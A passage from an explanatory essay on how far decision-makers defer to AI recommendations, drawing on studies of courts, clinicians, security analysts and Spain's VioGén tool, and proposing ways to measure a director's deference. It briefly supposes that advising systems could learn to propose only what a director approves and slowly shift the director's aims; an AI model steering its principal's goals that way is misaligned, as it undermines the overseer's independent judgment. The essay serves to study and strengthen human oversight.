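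Many of the disagreements came from knowledge that the companion lacked. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those came from a type of network tunnel that students at a university often set up, and the companion had no tool for finding this out. Analysts chose which alerts to give the companion, so these rates may not hold for alerts in general. Still, the results show that people with independent knowledge can use a system heavily without adopting its judgment.

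*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode the AI systems' alerts. In those four, the rate ranged from 12 to 38 percent.

Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. Officers can overrule its score, but they accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure from a 2014 study, so the figure may be out of date.

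A judicial review covered 98 cases in which a partner or former partner killed a woman whom VioGén had assessed. The program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Some low scores were therefore disastrously wrong, but these figures don't show that the officers could have recognized which ones. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025.

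Some agencies may not have enough people to review AI output at all, according to an IT official at the U.S. Department of Agriculture in October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

### Why a 95 percent approval rate doesn't reveal deference

An approval rate includes both decisions that the recommendation changed and decisions that would have been the same without it. The table shows three imaginary directors who each receive 100 recommendations to choose one of two options. The example assumes that a recommendation never puts a director off an option they would otherwise have chosen.

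| Director | Would have chosen the recommended option unaided | Approves | Decisions the recommendation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 95 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 50 |

A and B approve recommendations at the same rate, but the recommendations changed none of A's decisions and 40 of B's. C approves the fewest recommendations but defers the most.

Even A's figures don't prove that A decides independently. The systems may have learned what A approves of and stopped proposing anything else, in which case A influences the systems more than they influence A. Or A may have adopted the systems' preferences in earlier years and now reaches the same answers unaided. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what A wanted at the start.

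A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that an agreement rate can be a misleading measure of deference. After an arrest, judges there decide whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or require a cash deposit, and a risk tool recommends one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, computed the recommendation for 1,891 cases and showed it to the judge in a random half. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where they saw it and 69.9 percent where they didn't.

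So showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Without it, the judge would have disagreed with the tool in about 30 percent of cases, and showing it prevented about a fifth of those disagreements.

Advice had a much larger effect on 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked them to diagnose 100 images alone, then again three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Their first diagnoses matched the AI's in 801 of 1,300 cases, or 62 percent. In the other 499, the doctors adopted the AI's diagnosis 79 percent of the time. In the second reading, about 89 percent of all diagnoses matched the AI's.

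Professors adopted the AI's diagnosis in 66 percent of disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior ones. Expertise seems to have reduced deference without removing it, though only three professors took part. Some of the switching was probably unrelated to the AI, since in 33 cases doctors dropped a correct first diagnosis that the AI had agreed with.

Both results may reflect sensible behavior. The AI in the ear study was right on 95 percent of the images, while the doctors alone were right on 54 to 79 percent, depending on their seniority. The court tool's recommendations predicted missed court dates and new violent crimes less accurately than the judge's decisions did. In each case, people gave more weight to the better adviser, at least roughly.

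*Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, a small study of another medical tool, covered 90 cases of bacteria in the blood. Doctors' choices matched the tool's recommendation 87.8 percent of the time, and treatment changed in 68.9 percent of cases. Someone who knew only the first figure might think the tool had mostly confirmed what the doctors were already doing.

### Steady adoption or lasting discounting

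The findings support two opposite predictions. The director may gradually adopt the organization's views, or may keep discounting its advice and stay close to their own views.

Steady adoption requires that each revised view become the starting point for the next decision, that the systems' recommendations keep favoring the same direction, and that the director's weight on advice not fall much. The evidence on habits mostly supports the last condition. Software reviewers approved more over time, and testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the author's own research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to notice even obvious errors.

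None of this evidence shows that people's aims change. A reviewer who stops checking code carefully, for example, still wants the code to work. Fully supporting the adoption forecast would require evidence that people who approve an organization's proposals also come to want what it proposes.

A director will keep discounting advice only if they have information from outside the organization, enough time to use it, and a continuing attachment to their original aims. The best evidence that discounting can last comes from the courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to court judges, concludes that risk tools have at most a very modest effect on decisions and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. It cites work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that the influence of the tools' recommendations fell over time. In laboratory markets described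 in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people readily adopted a pricing algorithm but often overrode its individual recommendations.

Judges are unusually well placed to make decisions independently of a tool's advice. They hear from the defendant and the lawyers, decide each case afresh and know more law than is built into the tool. The tool produces a few scores and can't answer questions or write a brief. The foundation's director, however, gets most of their information from the systems that give the advice, and those systems can reply to every objection.

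The forecasts also disagree less than they seem to. The calculations in the section on repeated advice show that someone who gives each recommendation only modest weight can still end up adopting the adviser's view, unless something draws them back to their original one. A director who overrules a third of the AI's proposals could therefore still gradually adopt its views. The director's attachment to the original aims matters more, but the field studies don't measure it.

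Both forecasts could hold for the same director on different questions. The director seems most likely to adopt advice on new questions, where they have no earlier view, and to discount it on questions they have argued about in public for years. This is an inference from the experiments on first opinions, since no study has followed a principal on both kinds of question.

### Measuring deference inside an organization

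An organization could measure its director's deference by adapting the pension experiment. The director would write down a preferred decision before seeing a recommendation. A computer would then randomly select one of two recommendations to show the director, who would make the final decision. Both recommendations must meet standards the director has set, because seeing either one will probably make the director more likely to follow it.

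AI systems can easily supply the alternatives. An organization could ask several models for proposals, as Choi and colleagues did with two, and discard any proposals that fail the standards. Someone outside the organization should run the lottery. If the systems chose the pair, they could offer two versions of the same idea, and comparing the director's responses would not show the effect of what the versions had in common.

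The pass-through, calculated as in the pension experiment, would measure how much the director defers to the organization, and repeating the procedure every few months would show whether that deference is growing. A director who had agreed with the organization all along would have a pass-through near zero, however often they approved its proposals.

One person probably makes too few decisions to estimate pass-through precisely. Suppose the two recommendations are to spend 30 or 50 percent of a health budget on prevention, and the director's final shares vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the recommendation. With 40 decisions, a pass-through estimate of 0.40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.71. Each of two periods would need about 800 decisions for a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 between them to be twice its standard error.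 Adjusting for the director's recorded first views would reduce the noise, and several organizations could pool their results.

Pass-through also can't detect a slow change in the director's aims that both recommendations encourage. Detecting one would require asking the director the same questions every few months, such as how many treatments one graduation is worth, and comparing the answers with the first ones. The questions should be asked when no related proposal is pending. The answers could still change for other reasons, such as a visit to a school, so a comparison with similar directors who don't use the systems would help.

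The Dane County trial suggests a simpler addition, hiding the recommendation for a random share of decisions. This measures the effect of seeing any recommendation at all, including what the two alternatives share. The director makes those decisions with less help, so this method suits small grants better than large ones.

Recording a view first may also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If people are right 70 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 82.6 percent of the time. To match it by taking advice, a person who disagrees with the AI would have to accept 70 percent of its correct answers and only 30 percent of its wrong ones. A person who can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones can't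 do better than 80 percent. The calculation applies to questions with a right answer. It also assumes independence, which would not hold for a second person who has read the same AI-written briefings.

People may not like having to decide before they see advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this step reduced overreliance on an AI's recommendations, but people preferred and trusted designs without it. A busy director would have the same reason to skip it. Writing down a number may itself make people defer less. Asking for a first view on only a random share of decisions would save time and show how much asking affects how far people defer.

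Several easier checks measure how carefully the director reviews proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring written reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also describes testing reviewers with proposals that contain deliberate errors, which the system blocks before they can do harm.

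These checks would catch a director who approves everything without reading it, but not one who reads every proposal, writes a thoughtful reason for each approval and has come to share the organization's aims. A test with deliberate errors works only when someone knows the right answer. If a proposal valued one graduation at two treatments instead of three, the reviewer could call it an error only by comparing it with what the director had said before the systems began making proposals.
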